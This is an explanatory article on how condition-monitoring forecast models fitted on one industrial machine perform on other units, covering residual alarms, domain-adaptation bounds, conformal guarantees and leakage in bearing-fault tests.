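# Forecasting models moved between industrial machines: how reliably they work on units they were not fitted to

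## How monitoring systems use forecasts, and what changes on another machine

Condition monitoring means judging a machine's health from measurements taken while it runs, so that the operator can repair it when needed rather than on a fixed schedule. Many monitoring systems use a statistical model, fitted to data from healthy operation, to forecast what a sensor should read under current conditions. They treat a lasting gap between the forecast and the reading as a sign of damage. Engineers use this method on wind turbines, aircraft engines, compressors and gas wells.

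Operators often monitor a machine using a model fitted to data from another machine. For example, an operator may fit a model on one turbine and run it on forty others. Each physical machine is a unit. The source unit supplies the data used to fit the model, and the target unit is the one being monitored. The model's forecasts are useful on the target unit only to the extent that this unit, when healthy, behaves like the source unit.

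### From sensor to maintenance decision

Monitoring starts with sensors already on the machine. A wind turbine's control system logs temperatures, pressures, speeds, electrical output and weather. Engineers call these logs SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) data. Letzgus (2020), in *Change-point detection in wind turbine SCADA data for robust condition monitoring*, used data from 33 turbines that each recorded between 30 and 100 signals. Control systems often sample once a second, but because of limits on storage and access, analysts usually get only ten-minute averages, or 144 readings a day for each signal.

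Control systems already apply fixed limits to these readings and stop the turbine when one becomes dangerous. These limits are little help against slow damage because, as *Automatic Anomaly Detection in Offshore Wind SCADA Data* explains, a bearing that heats up gradually typically stays within its sensor's normal range. A bearing temperature of 60 °C may be normal at full power in July but indicate a fault on a calm night in January.

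A normal behaviour model takes those conditions into account. It predicts one reading, such as the temperature of a generator bearing, from others, such as wind speed, outside temperature, power, rotor speed and the temperatures of neighbouring components. Chesterman, Verstraeten and colleagues (2023), in *Overview of normal behavior modeling approaches for SCADA-based wind turbine condition monitoring*, built such models for five wind farms. They discarded the four months before each recorded failure and the month after it, because a model fitted on a failing machine would learn the failure as normal. They subtracted each signal's median across the farm, which removed most of the weather and seasonal effects that the turbines shared. Then they fitted a regression on about six months of healthy data per turbine. A penalised linear regression was enough, and they found no evidence that a neural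 network did better.

The residual is the measured value minus the predicted value, so a positive residual means the component is warmer than the model predicted. On a healthy unit, residuals should scatter around zero. *Condition monitoring and failure diagnosis for wind turbines* (Chesterman, 2024) modelled three wind farms. On one of them, the average size of the healthy residuals was below or only slightly above 1 °C for every temperature signal.

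The alarm threshold is the size a residual must reach before it counts, and it is a matter of choice. Wen and Chen (2026), in *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Pay Off for Industrial Monitoring?*, set it at the 95th percentile of the scores on the training data, so one training reading in twenty lies above it. At ten-minute intervals, a healthy machine would exceed that threshold about seven times a day, which is too often to send out a technician each time. Other designs put the threshold three or more standard deviations from zero. For bearing temperatures, usually only readings above the forecast matter, because damage tends to make a component hotter.

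Many systems also accumulate evidence over several readings before raising an alarm. *Transfer learning applications for anomaly detection in wind turbines* (2024) uses a counter that rises by one for each anomalous reading during normal operation and falls by one for each ordinary reading, staying between 0 and 1,000. Another method, the cumulative sum (CUSUM), subtracts a fixed allowance from each residual, adds up what remains and raises an alarm when the sum passes a limit. It catches small, lasting shifts that rarely push a single reading past a threshold.

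People decide how to respond to an alarm, and graded warnings give them time to do so. *A Scalable Predictive Maintenance Model for Detecting Wind Turbine Component Failures* (2019) revisits the case of a turbine in Italy whose generator bearing failed in 2016. The model gave its first warning on 26 April, a second-level warning on 9 May and the most severe one on 12 June. After the repair, the health indicator returned to normal. The nearly seven weeks between the first and last warnings are enough time to order a part and wait for calm weather. *Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets* (Wang, Li and Shi, 2026) explains that an early and reliable alarm gives operators this time to plan, a false alarm leads to an unnecessary intervention, and a missed or late alarm exposes the system to failure.

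### Power prediction and remaining useful life

Forecasts serve two other purposes in the same industries. The first is predicting output. A power curve gives a turbine's power under given operating conditions, mainly wind speed, but also wind direction, temperature and turbulence. *Domain-Adapted Power Curve for Cross-Farm Applications* (Chokhachian, Joseph and Ding, 2026) describes forecasting as the curve's main purpose. The operator enters a weather forecast and gets the expected power. The same curve can also serve as a normal behaviour model, because a turbine that produces less than its curve predicts may be losing efficiency. Planners want power curves for farms that do not exist yet. They can measure the wind at the site but not the power, so they have to get the curve from another source.

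The other purpose is estimating remaining useful life, the operating time or number of cycles left before a component must be replaced. When the cycle at which a component failed is known, its remaining useful life is that cycle minus the present one. Zhang, Prakash and Tang (2026) explain in *Towards Real-World RUL Prediction for Aircraft Compressors Under Variable Conditions* that a reliable estimate lets an airline avoid removing good components too early, prevent unscheduled repairs that strand aircraft, and plan workshop capacity.

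The three uses differ in how soon an error can be detected. The operator can compare a power forecast with the meter within the hour. A temperature alarm stays unconfirmed until somebody inspects the bearing. An estimate of remaining life can be checked only if the part runs until it fails, so a preventive replacement leaves the error unknown.

### Why operators move models between units

Newly installed and refurbished machines have little or no history. Sun and Fink (2025), in *Continuous Test-time Domain Adaptation for Efficient Fault Detection under Evolving Operating Conditions*, add that any early data may mostly show start-up behaviour. An older machine's history can also become outdated, because an oil refill or a new component can change what is normal. Chesterman says it takes several months after a replacement to collect enough data to fit a new model. Fault data are even scarcer,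 and a machine whose parts are always replaced in time may never record a fault.

Somebody also has to check, store and refit each model. Operators told Chesterman and colleagues that a separate set of models for each turbine would be an unacceptable maintenance burden, so the researchers fitted one model per signal for a whole farm. They monitored seven temperatures, so a farm of 100 turbines would need 7 models rather than 700.

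In some cases transfer is the only option. Only 4 of the 64 turbines at the Wikinger offshore wind farm have strain gauges on their foundations (Black, Häckell and Kolios, 2025, *Population-based structural health monitoring*), so any estimate of fatigue in the other 60 must rely on measurements from those 4.

### What the operator can do with the target unit's data

The option that takes the least work is zero-shot transfer, in which the operator runs the model on the target unit without fitting it to that unit's data. The model may still use the unit's sensor readings as inputs. *Tyan-WP* (2026), a wind power model pretrained on more than 126,000 turbine sites, takes recent local power and weather measurements at a new site, but its parameters do not change. Papers use the term "zero-shot" differently, so each paper's definition is worth checking. Wang and colleagues call their method zero-shot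 because it trains on no fault data from the target unit, although it does train on that unit's healthy data. Results for large general-purpose models are mixed. Wen and Chen found that one was better than small fitted models at forecasting electricity meter readings, but that another was far worse than such models at recognising worn engines in simulated data.

Recalibration adjusts only a threshold, an offset or a scale, without changing the model itself. Fine-tuning continues training some or all of the model's parameters on target data. *Transfer learning applications for anomaly detection in wind turbines* tests both with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses all the readings into a few numbers and then reconstructs them. A poor reconstruction signals an anomaly. One variant resets only the threshold. A second also retrains the decoder, the half of the network that reconstructs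 the readings, and a third retrains the whole network at a tenth of the original learning rate. All three need one to three months of target data. The study compares them with refitting, which here means training a new model on a full year of data from the target unit.

Domain adaptation methods make source and target data, or the model's internal representations of them, more similar. One simple version gives more weight to source readings taken under conditions that are common on the target unit. These methods are not guaranteed to help. Black and colleagues describe negative transfer, in which knowledge from the source makes predictions worse than they would have been using the target unit's data alone. They expect it most when the two machines are least alike.

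Every method that uses data from the target unit assumes that the unit was healthy when it produced the data. If a fault was already developing, the adjustment treats it as normal and hides it. Sun and Fink raise this objection to methods that keep adapting while the machine runs, since any new batch of readings may contain the fault the system is meant to find.

Engineers use a leave-one-unit-out test to check whether a model works on units it was not fitted to. They exclude each unit in turn from training and evaluate the model on it, as Chokhachian and colleagues do with 66 turbines. Including any of that unit's data in training would cause leakage, in which information about the test data enters training and inflates the score. Wen and Chen cut engine records into windows of 30 cycles, each starting one cycle after the last, so neighbouring windows share 29 cycles. A random split would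 put near-copies of the test windows into training, so they keep all of an engine's windows on the same side of the split.

### How two units differ

Suppose that under operating conditions x a healthy source unit would read S(x), a healthy target unit would read T(x), and the fitted model predicts f(x). A fault adds d to the reading, and random noise adds e. The residual on the target unit is then

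r = [T(x) − S(x)] + [S(x) − f(x)] + d + e.

The alarm responds to the sum, so a fault of 3 °C has the same effect on it as a harmless difference of 3 °C between two healthy machines. Distribution shift is the general name for any difference between the data a model was fitted on and the data it is used on. It can contribute to either bracketed term.

Covariate shift is a change in how often operating conditions occur, while the response to each condition stays the same. For example, a source turbine in a sheltered valley may seldom reach full power, while a target turbine on a ridge runs at full power for days. T(x) equals S(x), so the first bracket is zero. Covariate shift would not harm a model that was accurate under all conditions, but this model was fitted to few readings at full power, so its error may be large where the ridge turbine often operates.

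In a conditional shift, the machine responds differently to the same conditions. Letzgus shows a gearbox bearing that ran clearly hotter after technicians exchanged a cooling fluid during scheduled maintenance, although the wind and load had not changed. More data from the source unit cannot correct the resulting error, because it comes from the change in the machine's response and not from how well the model fits the source unit. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) calls it concept shift when only the response changes.

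Whether a shift is covariate or conditional depends on the model's inputs. On one of Chesterman's wind farms, the turbines began to supply reactive power, a service to the electricity grid that heats the generator windings. The models had been trained on data from before this change, so they predicted temperatures that were too low, and false alarms rose. This is a covariate shift, a new operating condition, if the model has reactive power as an input, but a conditional shift if it doesn't, because the same wind and output now go with a hotter generator. Sun and Fink make a similar distinction in their method, separating control variables, which operators or controllers set, from sensor measurements. They assume that a change in the control variables is not in itself a sign of a fault.

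Sensors can also differ between machines. The two farms in *Transfer learning applications for anomaly detection in wind turbines* supply 240 and 30 sensor signals, and a network built for 240 inputs cannot run on 30. Smaller differences are harder to notice. Black and colleagues point out that two sensors in nominally the same position still give different data, and *From Physics to Machine Learning and Back* (Fink, Nejjar and colleagues, 2025) lists sensor type and calibration among the causes of shift.

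Finally, units age at different speeds. According to Zhang and colleagues, total service lives within a real fleet can differ by a factor of three or four for the same component design. If one compressor lasts 10,000 hours and another 30,000, then after 5,000 hours of use the first has 5,000 left and the second 25,000. A model fitted to the first will greatly underestimate the remaining life of the second. Differences in ageing matter most for predicting remaining useful life, but they also affect normal behaviour models, since a worn but healthy machine may not run like a new one.

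The signals from a single unit can also change over time. Letzgus examined 600 signals from 33 turbines over roughly two and a half years and found abrupt or gradual changes in a third of them, and in more than half of the gearbox signals. Some changes came from real faults and others from failing sensors or maintenance work. The accuracy of a model fitted on the target unit can therefore change too, which makes it an unstable baseline for comparison.

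### A bearing that runs three degrees hotter

Suppose a model of a bearing's temperature has residuals with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1.5 °C on the healthy unit it was fitted to. The operator sets the threshold at three standard deviations, or 4.5 °C. If the residuals are independent and normally distributed, each has a 0.135% chance of exceeding the threshold while the unit is healthy. At 144 readings a day, that is about one every five days.

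Now the operator moves the model to a unit that runs 3 °C hotter under the same conditions. The residuals there average 3 °C, only one standard deviation below the threshold, so 15.9% of healthy readings exceed it, about 23 a day. On a unit that runs 3 °C cooler, the alarm becomes less sensitive to faults. A fault that adds 4.5 °C would push half of all readings over the threshold on the source unit. On the cooler unit, the same fault raises the average residual only to 1.5 °C, and about 2% of readings trigger the alarm.

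| Unit | Readings over threshold per day, healthy | Readings over threshold per day, with a fault adding 4.5 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Source unit | 0.2 | 72 (50%) |
| Target unit, 3 °C hotter | 23 (16%) | 141 (98%) |
| Target unit, 3 °C cooler | practically none | 3.3 (2%) |

The healthy hot unit exceeds the threshold seven times as often as the damaged cool one, so an operator who ranked the machines by exceedances would inspect the healthy one first.

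The standard deviation of 1.5 °C in this example implies an average error of 1.2 °C, close to what Chesterman reports. The 3 °C offset is on the large side. Chesterman and colleagues describe a bearing that always runs 1 or 2 °C warmer than another, and they saw no sign that such differences seriously hampered their analysis. An offset of 1 °C would produce 1.4 exceedances a day in this example, and 2 °C about 7. Chesterman is more cautious in a later thesis, warning that uncorrected differences lead to too many or too few anomalies on certain turbines.

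Real residuals are not independent, because a bearing takes time to warm and cool, so readings ten minutes apart tend to be similar. *Data-driven online monitoring of wind turbines* (2017) thins the readings to one every four hours before it fits its regression and draws control limits. Dependence leaves the average number of exceedances unchanged but bunches them, so the source unit might stay below the threshold for weeks and then exceed it several times in one afternoon. The normal distribution is a stronger assumption, because the 0.135% figure depends on the distribution's extreme tail. If only the mean and standard deviation are known, the guaranteed upper limit is 10% of healthy readings above the threshold, or 14 a day.

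Rules that accumulate evidence change the balance between false alarms and missed faults but do not remove their cause. A counter that rises with each exceedance and falls otherwise climbs steadily only when more than half the readings exceed the threshold. It would raise no alarm on the healthy hot unit, but on the cool unit it would miss any fault below 7.5 °C. Chesterman gives the usual settings for a CUSUM as an allowance of half the shift sought, here 2.25 °C, and a limit of five standard deviations, here 7.5 °C. Under the same assumptions, a CUSUM with these settings detects the fault on the source unit after about four readings on average. On the healthy hot unit it raises a false alarm after about ten readings, or less than two hours. On the cool unit it takes six and a half days on average to detect the fault.

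If the offset is constant, the operator can average the residuals over a healthy period and subtract the result, as Chesterman proposes. Both target units then behave like the source unit. If the residuals were independent, one day of data would be enough to estimate the offset to within about 0.25 °C, but real residuals are correlated, so it takes longer. The difference between two machines may also depend on load. If the hot unit matches the source unit at idle and runs 6 °C hotter at full power, its average offset may still be 3 °C. Subtracting that average makes the unit appear 3 °C too hot at full power, which causes false alarms, and 3 °C too cool at idle, which hides faults.

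## What theory can guarantee for an unseen machine

An operator needs data from the target unit in healthy operation to measure an offset and subtract it. Until those data exist, trust in the forecast depends on assumptions about how the two machines are related. One body of theory covers which assumptions are enough to justify that trust. Another covers what can be inferred about the next machine from tests on a sample of others.

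### A bound on the error after transfer

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, considered models that sort readings into two classes, such as healthy and faulty. They measured error as the probability of choosing the wrong class. For every model in a chosen family, they proved that

target error ≤ source error + ½D + λ.

The source error is how often the model is wrong on the unit that supplied its data. D measures how differently the two units operate, counting only differences that change how often models in this family disagree with each other. Any two models in the family have a disagreement rate on each unit, and D is twice the largest difference between those two rates for any pair. If two models disagree whenever a unit runs at full power and agree otherwise, and the source unit spends 5% of its time at full power and the target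 unit 40%, then D is at least 0.7.

The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single model in the family can reach. It is small when one model could forecast accurately for both machines.

The proof compares the transferred model with the best joint model, h*. On the target unit, the transferred model can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on the target unit exceeds their rate on the source unit by at most ½D. On the source unit, they disagree only where one of them is wrong. Combining these three facts gives the bound.

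An engineer can estimate the first term from source records. They can estimate the second from operating data alone, by training a classifier to distinguish source readings from target readings. The third term includes the error of h* on the target unit, so estimating it requires outcomes from that unit. An unbuilt wind farm or a part that has yet to fail has no such outcomes, and temperature readings can serve as outcomes only if the unit was healthy when they were recorded.

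Another version of the bound replaces λ with the average difference between the correct answers on the two domains, S(x) and T(x). Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues expected this difference to be small in practice. One of their examples was a spam filter moved between email users, who mostly agree on what spam is. But two bearings under the same load can differ in temperature by several degrees.

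### Two turbines with identical inputs

The same reasoning applies to forecasts of a quantity. *Domain Adaptation* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2009) extended the approach to general measures of error. The proof above also holds for average absolute error, with disagreement measured in degrees.

Suppose two turbines meet the same wind, load and outside temperature in the same proportions. A model forecasts the source turbine's bearing temperature perfectly, but the target turbine's bearing, though healthy, runs 3 °C hotter at every load. The source error is zero, and so is any measure of distance between the two input distributions, because they are identical. The model's forecasts for the target are still 3 °C too low at every reading.

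The λ term accounts for the whole error. A compromise model that forecasts 1 °C above the source bearing is wrong by 1 °C on the source unit and 2 °C on the target unit, a total of 3 °C. Any other compromise gives the same total, and no model gives a lower one, so λ is 3 °C. The bound therefore allows a target error of 3 °C, which is the error that occurs.

Now suppose the target bearing might instead run 3 °C cooler. Its inputs would look the same. The two possible temperatures are 6 °C apart, so any correction computed from the inputs alone will be off by at least 3 °C in one of the two cases.

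### What no algorithm can do without target outcomes

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) turned this kind of argument into theorems in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*. They examined three assumptions: covariate shift, a small D and a small λ. A small D and a small λ are enough together, as the bound shows, but covariate shift with only one of them is not. For both of those insufficient combinations, they constructed cases in which every algorithm has at least a 50% chance of an error rate of 50% or more, however much source data and unlabelled target data it receives.

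Two turbines can illustrate one of their constructions. The source turbine logs wind speeds of 5.1, 5.3, 5.5 m/s and so on, and the target turbine logs 5.2, 5.4, 5.6 m/s and so on. A model that uses a single cut-off speed can barely distinguish the two sets of inputs. But no speed occurs on both machines, so the assumption that they respond the same way to the same conditions holds trivially, even if the source bearing is always cool and the target bearing always hot.

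Real bearing temperatures vary smoothly with wind speed, which rules out this particular pattern. But relying on smoothness adds an assumption that data from the source unit cannot confirm for the target. The theorems also concern the worst case, so they show that no guarantee exists but not how often transfers fail. The paper acknowledges that adaptation often works in practice.

Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, found that the data requirement can be prohibitive even under much stronger assumptions, because it increases without limit with the number of distinct conditions. In some settings, however, most of the required sample can be unlabelled readings from the target machine, which are usually easy to collect.

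### Importance weighting

If covariate shift is the only difference between two units, a standard correction is to weight each source reading by the share of target readings taken under the same conditions, divided by the share of source readings taken under those conditions. The weighted average error on the source unit then equals the average error on the target unit, so fitting to the weighted data amounts to fitting for the target.

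Suppose 5% of 10,000 source readings were taken at full power, but the target unit spends 40% of its time there. Full-power readings then get a weight of 8 and the rest get 0.63. Uneven weights make an average noisier. By the usual formula, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares, these 10,000 readings are equivalent to about 2,800 equally weighted ones. If only 10 of the readings were at full power, each would get a weight of 400, and the full set would be equivalent to about 62. If none were, calculating the weight would require dividing by zero. The source data would contain no information about full power, and the model's forecast there would be pure extrapolation.

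Weighting can also do harm when the response differs. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues give a pair of examples that can be restated for a bearing. A model predicts whether the bearing is cool or hot using only one load cut-off, with cool below it and hot above. The source bearing is cool up to 70% load, hot from 70% to 90%, and cool again above 90%, where a second fan starts. If source loads are spread evenly, the best cut-off is 70%, which misclassifies a tenth of the readings.

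The target unit always runs above 90% load. If it has a second fan, the unweighted model gets every target reading wrong, and weighting corrects them all. If it has no second fan, the unweighted model gets every reading right, and weighting makes them all wrong. The source data and the target's loads are the same in both cases, so the engineer cannot use them to decide whether to apply weighting.

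### Aligning representations can raise the target error

Many domain adaptation methods train a neural network to convert readings into internal features that have the same distribution on both units. This training drives D, measured on those features, towards zero. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) showed that it can also increase λ.

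In their example, source inputs lie between −1 and 0, and the upper half belongs to class 1. Target inputs lie between 1 and 2, and the lower half belongs to class 1. One rule, "class 1 between −0.5 and 1.5", classifies both sets correctly. Shifting the source inputs up by one and the target inputs down by one aligns them perfectly, since both then fill the range from 0 to 1. But the upper half is now class 1 on the source and class 0 on the target, so any rule is wrong about each point on exactly one of the two. The two error rates therefore always add up to 100%, which raises λ from 0 to 1, and a model that fits the source better does worse on the target.

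The problem arises more generally when faults are more common in one data set than in the other. Suppose half the source readings come from faulty operation, while the target unit is faulty 1% of the time. If the features have identical distributions, the classifier must flag the same share of readings on both units. A classifier that is perfect on the source flags half of them, so at least 49% of the target readings are false alarms. Zhao and colleagues prove a general lower bound, which gives a combined error of at least 14% here, though they note that the bound is not always tight.

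They also trained a standard alignment network on four transfers between image sets of handwritten and printed digits. Accuracy on the target set rose within the first ten iterations and then gradually declined. Someone without target labels would have seen only the accuracy on the source training data, which kept improving.

Structural engineers face the same difficulty when they move damage classifiers between bridges or aircraft parts. Poole, Gardner and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-informed transfer learning for SHM via feature selection*, illustrate it with two data sets that align equally well, one with matching labels and one with "damaged" and "undamaged" swapped. An engineer without target labels cannot tell the two cases apart. They warn that swapped labels lead to needless inspections or missed maintenance, and propose checking first whether the healthy structures vibrate in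 similar patterns, which adds physical knowledge that the input distributions lack.

Even a few target outcomes help. *Active transfer learning for structural health monitoring* (Poole, Dervilis and colleagues, 2025) uses the classifier's uncertainty to decide when an inspection would be most informative, which reduced the number of labels needed on three laboratory bridges. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues showed that if a fraction α of the weight goes to target outcomes and the rest to source outcomes, the weighted error differs from the true target error by at most (1 − α)(½D + λ). A larger α reduces the harm from a mismatch between machines but makes the fit depend more on a small, noisy sample.

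### Counting units instead of readings

All these results compare one source with one target. An operator with a fleet can instead ask how likely the model is to work on the next unit if it has worked on several others it was not fitted to.

Each unit counts as one example of how units differ, however long its record. A year of ten-minute data from 66 turbines contains about 3.5 million readings but only 66 examples of how one turbine differs from another. Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Generalization bounds and sample complexity for remaining useful life prediction*, likewise treat each complete run to failure as one observation. They bound the gap between a model's error on its training units and its error across the fleet. This bound shrinks with the square root of the number of units, so halving it takes about four times as many failures.

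The bound is weak as an absolute guarantee. For 100 engines and a small recurrent network, it is nearly twice the largest possible squared error. After calibrating a constant on published results, Le and Nguyen estimate that reaching an error of 20 cycles on a standard set of simulated aircraft engines would take about 200 training engines. Published models, however, reached 12 to 14 cycles with 100 engines.

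A simpler argument bounds the new unit's error without any assumption about the model. Suppose a model is fitted to some units and then run unchanged on n others, and each of the n is scored by a single figure, such as its average forecast error or its false alarms per month. The new unit is scored the same way. If these n + 1 units are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable, as it would be if they had been drawn at random from one fleet, then each is equally likely to have the largest error. The new unit's error is therefore no larger than the worst of the n with probability at least n/(n + 1), which is 95% for 19 held-out units and 99% for 99.

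This is the core idea of conformal prediction, a family of methods that base guarantees on ranks instead of an assumed distribution. An operator with more units does not have to use the largest error. With 39 held-out units, the second-largest error also gives a 95% guarantee, because the new unit's error exceeds it in at most 2 of the 40 possible ranks.

The guarantee is for one new unit. If the operator moves the model to 40 new units, the chance that none does worse than the worst of the 19 test units is only 19/59, or 32%. The guarantee is also an average over the possible sets of 19 test units. A particular set may contain only easy cases, and there is a 14% chance that more than a tenth of a large fleet would do worse than all 19.

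A pass-or-fail test can limit how large a share of the fleet would plausibly fail. The operator sets a limit in advance, for instance no more than one false alarm a month, and counts how many held-out units break it. If a share p of the fleet would fail, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent units is (1 − p)ⁿ. If no unit fails, setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper confidence limit on the fleet's failure rate, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

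| Held-out units | Chance that the next unit is no worse than the worst of them (at least) | Same, for 40 new units at once (at least) | Failure rate still possible after no failures, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.9% | 20% | 25.9% |
| 19 | 95.0% | 32% | 14.6% |
| 66 | 98.5% | 62% | 4.4% |
| 99 | 99.0% | 71% | 3.0% |

A model that succeeds on all ten units tested could still fail on a quarter of the fleet. With 66 units, a single failure raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 4.4% to about 7%. The limit for missed faults depends only on the units that developed a fault. If 10 of 66 turbines had a bearing fault and the model caught all ten, it could still miss the fault in 26% of turbines that develop one.

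These formulas apply only approximately to leave-one-unit-out tests, because with 66 turbines the engineer fits 66 slightly different models and then usually puts a 67th, fitted on all the turbines, into service. In *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios*, Duchi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) recover an exact guarantee by widening the interval to include the lowest and highest forecasts of all the leave-one-out models. A less cautious version failed in their experiments. Setting some units aside once and never training on them avoids the problem but leaves less training data.

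### Prediction intervals for a new unit

Operators may also want a range around each forecast that contains the measured value, say, 90% of the time. The ordinary conformal method collects the absolute residuals from held-out data and uses roughly their 90th percentile as the half-width of the range. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023) explain in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* that pooling residuals from several groups invalidates the 90% guarantee, because readings from the same group resemble each other more than they resemble readings from other groups.

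Hierarchical conformal prediction gives each of K held-out units the same total weight, 1/(K + 1), and divides it equally among that unit's readings. The remaining 1/(K + 1) represents the new unit and is assigned to an infinitely large residual. If the units are exchangeable, and so are the readings within each unit, the interval contains a reading from a new unit with at least the chosen probability. Because of the infinite residual, a 90% interval has finite width only with at least 9 held-out units, and a 95% interval only with at least 19, regardless of the number of readings.

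That guarantee is an average over units, so a 90% interval could contain every reading on nine machines and none on the tenth. Duchi and colleagues offer a guarantee closer to what a maintenance planner needs. For example, it can ensure with probability 95% that the interval contains at least 90% of the new unit's readings. For each held-out unit, they find the residual size that covers 90% of its readings, then apply the rank argument to those sizes. With 19 units and a probability of 95%, the largest size sets the interval's width. The readings within a unit need not be independent, so the method suits temperatures that rise and fall slowly. The resulting intervals can be wide, and they propose using a little data from the new unit to narrow them.

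*Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) uses half of the first few readings from a new unit to adjust the forecast to that unit, and adds the other half to the calibration data. The coverage guarantee still holds under assumptions that monitoring data often violate, including that readings within a unit are independent once the unit is known, and that the length of a unit's record is unrelated to how the unit behaves. The second assumption fails in run-to-failure data, where the length of the record is the unit's lifetime. The paper tests the method on simulations and census incomes, so its performance on machines is unknown.

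Liu (2026), in *From fleet trajectories to single-cell promises*, measured how far coverage for a single unit can differ from coverage across the fleet, using 124 battery cells that had been charged and discharged until they wore out. Liu forecast each cell's remaining capacity one cycle ahead, with ordinary pooled 90% intervals. When the cells were divided at random, the intervals contained 90.6% of all test values, but 28% of the cells had coverage below 85%, and the worst cell in a typical split had 64%. On the data set's official split, one cell's intervals contained the true value in 1.4% of its 148 cycles, a failure that an operator could not have detected from the fleet figure alone.

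### When the new unit is not a random draw

Exchangeability depends on how the test units were selected. It fails if engineers chose the held-out machines for their clean records, or if the new machine is a later model, operates in a different climate or runs updated control software. It can also fail simply because the fleet ages, since the units held out last year were a year younger than the same fleet is now.

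In Liu's battery data, coverage across all cells fell to 79.9% when calibration used cells from 2017 and testing used a 2018 batch charged differently. Random regroupings of the same size almost always gave coverage between 85% and 94%, so chance does not explain the drop. For cells of another chemistry, tested in another laboratory, coverage was 28.6%.

Liu also tried giving more weight to calibration cells that resembled the new one early in life. In the random splits, this helped the cells with the lowest coverage, raising the tenth percentile from 75% to 83%. On the 2018 batch, it cut overall coverage from 79.9% to 57.5%, because the cells with the most similar early measurements did not have similar forecast errors. When capacity was expressed in absolute units, however, weighting left coverage almost unchanged. Liu concludes that the variety of cells in the calibration set, not the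 number of cycles, limits how much weighting can help.

Conformal prediction has a weighted form for covariate shift, but *Selection from Hierarchical Data with Conformal e-values* (2025) notes that its guarantee assumes the ratio between the two input distributions is known. The guarantee also assumes that the relationship between inputs and response stays the same, so the method would not widen the interval for the bearing that runs 3 °C hotter.

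The rank argument may need to count whole farms instead of single machines. Turbines on one farm share a site, a maintenance crew and often a production batch, so 66 tested turbines count as a sample of 66 only for predictions about other turbines on that farm. If the operator moves the model to a different farm, the sample is one farm, and the rank argument gives a probability of 1/2 that the model does no worse there than on the tested farm.

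## Controlled experiments, and how published models are usually tested

The rank argument requires scores from units that were not in the model's training data. Published studies of fault diagnosis seldom report such scores. Most of the evidence on how much this matters comes from bearings on laboratory test rigs, where researchers can deliberately damage a part and record it at a chosen speed and load.

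A rolling bearing has an inner ring, an outer ring, and, between them, balls or rollers held apart by a cage. A sensor nearby records vibration more than ten thousand times a second. The model takes a short segment of that recording, often one second long, and classifies the bearing as healthy or as having a fault in a particular part. In these experiments, the unit is the bearing.

### How a model learns to recognise a bearing

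No two bearings vibrate in exactly the same way, because they differ slightly in shape, fit and mounting. On most rigs, each bearing has the same condition throughout the experiment. If bearing 7 always has the damaged outer ring, a model can label it correctly by detecting the pattern that outer-ring damage produces in any bearing, or by relying on vibrations peculiar to bearing 7, which doesn't help with a new bearing.

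Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, demonstrated this with simulated data from 48 bearings, half of them faulty. Three features indicated the fault, averaging 1.5 on faulty bearings and 0 on healthy ones, with random noise of standard deviation 1. Another 48 features each marked one bearing, averaging 8 on that bearing with the same noise. The best possible rule for new bearings is to average the three fault features and classify the bearing as faulty if the result exceeds 0.75. This rule is right 90.3% of the time.

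A logistic regression, which classifies by a weighted sum of all 51 features, scored above 90.3% on new samples from its training bearings. It could do so only by using the identity features, which are much stronger than the fault features. A small decision tree, limited to three yes-or-no questions in a row, could memorise only a few bearings. The regression scored higher on familiar bearings, so an engineer who tested only on those would have chosen it, but the tree was more accurate on new bearings once the training set contained four or more bearings.

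A random split produces this misleading test. Researchers cut the recordings into segments, shuffle them, train the model on most and test it on the rest, so nearly every bearing appears in both the training and test sets. Vieira and colleagues use "segmentation-level leakage" for cases where both sets contain segments of the same recording. Bearing-level leakage occurs when the sets contain different recordings of the same bearing. These may be repeat recordings at the same speed and load (a repetition-wise split) or recordings under different conditions (a condition-wise split).

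A condition-wise split tests a model on a load or speed absent from its training data, but recordings of the same bearing can fall on both sides of the split, and the bearing's own signature can persist from one load to another. A bearing-wise split avoids this by putting all of a bearing's recordings on the same side. Leakage is still possible if, for example, every recording of a fault contains electrical interference that the healthy recordings lack. Scaling the data with averages from the whole data set, or choosing between models by their test scores, also passes information from the test data into training.

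### One model, familiar and unfamiliar bearings

Wheat, von Mohrenschildt and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Data Leakage in Vibration Signals Used for Bearing Fault Diagnosis*, tested six common diagnosis methods on real recordings from McMaster University and Paderborn University, dividing the data in three ways. Accuracy fell by over 40% depending on the split. Some methods did very well on the McMaster data, but the researchers did not expect those results to hold elsewhere because of possible leakage.

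Vieira and colleagues point out that each split in this design also changed the training data. Reserving whole bearings for testing leaves fewer to learn from, so a lower score could reflect a poorer training set rather than the removal of leakage. They therefore trained a neural network once per split, kept it fixed, and changed only the test recordings.

They scored it by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that the model gives a higher fault score to a random recording with the fault than to a random one without it. Guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking 100%. The scores below are averages over fault types. The ranges cover three ways of presenting the signal to the network: the raw vibration, its frequency spectrum, and the spectrum of its envelope, which brings out repeated impacts.

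| Test recordings | Ottawa | Paderborn | Case Western |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearings absent from training | 87.3–90.2% | 54.3–77.0% | 63.2–64.3% |
| Training bearings, at a new load, speed or fault severity | 90.2–94.2% | 86.9–92.3% | 99.8–100% |
| Training bearings, repeat recordings | not tested | 98.6–100% | not tested |
| Unused parts of the training recordings | 99.9–100% | 98.6–100% | 100% |

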